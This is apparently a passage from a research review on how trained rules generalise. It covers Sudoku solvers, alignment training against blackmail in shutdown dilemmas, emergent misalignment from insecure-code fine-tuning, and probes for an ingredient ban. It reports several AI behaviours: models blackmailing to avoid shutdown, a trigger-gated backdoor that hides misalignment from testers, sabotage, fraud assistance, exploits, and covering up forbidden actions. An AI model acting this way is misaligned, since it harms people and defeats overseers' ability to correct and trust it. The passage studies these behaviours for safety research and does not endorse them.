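The comparison favors NeurASP, though, because its network only reads digits from pictures, and removing clues does not change how the digits look. Fewer clues could even help. If the network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, it reads all of them correctly in 71% of puzzles with 34 clues and 84% of puzzles with 17. After a misreading, the solver either finds no solution or returns a valid grid for the wrong puzzle. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this by applying the 100% figure only to the digits as the network perceived them. A fairer test would change the handwriting as well as the number of clues.

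They answer that the mismatch is the reason for using a solver. When the rules are written down, the network only has to read the puzzle and the solver does the reasoning, which is why NeurASP needed only 25 training examples. RRN, a network that had to work out the rules from solved puzzles, needed 216,000. This is a good argument about how to build a Sudoku program, but it doesn't help predict what a network will do with a rule it has learned, because NeurASP's network never learned the rules.

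Puzzles with fewer clues are harder as well as less familiar. Even a person who knows the rules perfectly may fail to solve one, so both difficulty and unfamiliarity contribute to the drop from 98.3% to 3.2%. But the networks also broke the rules, which a person who got stuck could avoid by leaving the remaining squares blank.

SATNet and AKOrN learned from solved grids, without a semantic loss or a similar penalty, so their results don't show how well a penalty would work on grids with fewer clues. The gap between 3.2% and 89.5% also suggests that the network's design matters a lot. Kong and colleagues cite a proof that any trained model must be wrong on some inputs, but the proof doesn't establish how common those inputs are.

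Their practical conclusion still holds despite these objections. Software can check a completed grid in less than a microsecond. A system could accept AKOrN's answer when it passes this check and send the other 10.5% of puzzles to a solver. No invalid grid would then reach the user, whatever the puzzles looked like. More attempts by the network can raise its average score but can't guarantee that a particular answer is correct.

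### Reasons, advice and near-copies of a test

Alignment training is meant to give a language model general dispositions, such as honesty, without expressing them as formulas. Developers cannot list every situation in which honesty matters, so they depend on the training carrying over to new ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, used fictional dilemmas to test whether trained-in rules hold on new inputs. In one, a model has the chance to blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the dilemmas. The researchers then trained it further on different kinds of text.

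| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed a model declining to do wrong in a situation much like the test, yet training on them made surprisingly little difference. To obtain the reasoning in the next row, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI in the world. They deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned to respond that way without them. The procedure resembles distillation from a rule-corrected teacher, except that the teacher is the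 same model with a better prompt.

In the conversations in the last row, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. They are much less like the test, because the model never acts on its own, but training on them achieved the same result with about 1/28 of the text. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test had not improved the results of such audits. Anthropic had used near-copies in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

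Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, so the advice format achieved little by itself. The effect of the reasons is hard to isolate, because the rewriting that added them may also have improved the answers in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Neither mentioned blackmail scenarios like those in the test, but together they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, even though later training can undo the effects of earlier training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude found training methods that improved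 benchmark scores for all ten kinds of misbehaviour it worked on. The researchers did not test whether those gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In July 2026 the company published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents show that alignment training does not prevent every kind of misbehaviour, but by themselves they are not enough to show whether the training failed to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues also tested their methods on only a limited set of scenarios and cannot fully explain why the methods work.

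### When narrow training spreads too far

Training on a narrow task can also have unwanted effects on how a model responds to unrelated inputs. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example by recommending that AI enslave humanity, while the original model gave none.

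The earlier conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), describes two variations. In one, the user in the training examples asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The model still learns to write insecure code, but the wider misalignment does not appear. In the other, the model writes insecure code only when the prompt contains a trigger, and its misalignment on other subjects also appears only then, so someone who tested the model without knowing the trigger would find nothing wrong.

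The security-class experiment raises a problem for training a disposition with a logical loss. This loss depends only on how probable the permitted outputs are. A formula about whether code is secure would score a program the same whether a student or an unsuspecting customer asked for it. In the experiment, however, that difference in context changed how the model behaved on other subjects. A model's score on the formula would therefore be a poor guide to the wider effects of the training.

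The alignment results also suggest that developers who use logical losses could apply the same rule to varied subjects and wordings, as Calanzone and colleagues did on a small scale, and combine the penalty with text that explains the rule. They could then test the network on inputs very different from the training examples. But no experiment here compares a logical loss with and without explanations. The alignment studies used large language models, which had already been trained on a great deal of text about ethics and motives. A small image classifier lacks the knowledge that an explanation would draw on, so the results may not transfer to it.

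### Looking for the rule inside the network

A developer who could find the rule inside a network could rely less on guessing which inputs to test. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tried to find a simple ban this way. Agarwal fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitating recipes that used substitutes. Another learned through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for each banned ingredient it left out.

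The ban carried over well to 100 dishes that were not in the training data, including some from cuisines that were rare in that data. When asked which ingredients they would choose, the trained versions avoided all five banned ingredients for about 90% of the dishes, compared with 4% for the original model.

However, the models had learned to avoid mentioning the banned ingredients, not just to avoid cooking with them. Agarwal also asked what a professional chef would put in the traditional dish, a question whose correct answer often includes those ingredients. The original model named at least one of them for 93% of the dishes, which fell to 36% after imitation and 14% after reinforcement learning. Agarwal then tried rewarding a model for leaving the ingredients out of its own cooking and including them when describing a chef's, but it ended up including them almost everywhere.

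When Agarwal asked the trained models for ingredients that a traditional chef would use but they would avoid, they named on average fewer than 0.2 of the five banned ingredients. Adding 20 training examples that listed these ingredients did not change this figure.

Agarwal trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict which of the five ingredients would be missing from the recipe. The probes used activity recorded at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. After training on 900 dishes, the best probe was right 83.8% of the time on the other 100.

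Some ingredients are nearly always present or nearly always absent, so always guessing the usual answer for each ingredient, without using the network, is right 77.4% of the time. The probe beats this baseline by 6.4 percentage points, nearly all of it from soy sauce and sugar. Even this gain may be unrelated to the ban. A Scandinavian salmon dish would not contain soy sauce anyway, so a probe that detects the cuisine can predict that soy sauce is absent.

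A more basic problem is that garlic appeared in 81% of the recipes used to test the probes. A model that leaves all five banned ingredients out of 90% of dishes can include garlic in at most 10%. The recipes therefore don't appear to come from a model that had learned the ban, and the probes may have measured little more than ordinary knowledge of cooking.

Even when the data are sound, a successful probe shows only that information is present in the network's activity, not that the network uses it to choose an output. A probe may also fail because it was applied in the wrong place. Agarwal examined only one position in the text and four of the model's layers. To find out whether a representation produces compliance, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes, as Nadaf did for misaligned answers.

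Agarwal suggests repeating the experiment with a ban on an outdated function in a programming library. Software could then determine from the task whether the function would have been relevant, and so separate programs that avoid it because of the ban from programs that never needed it.
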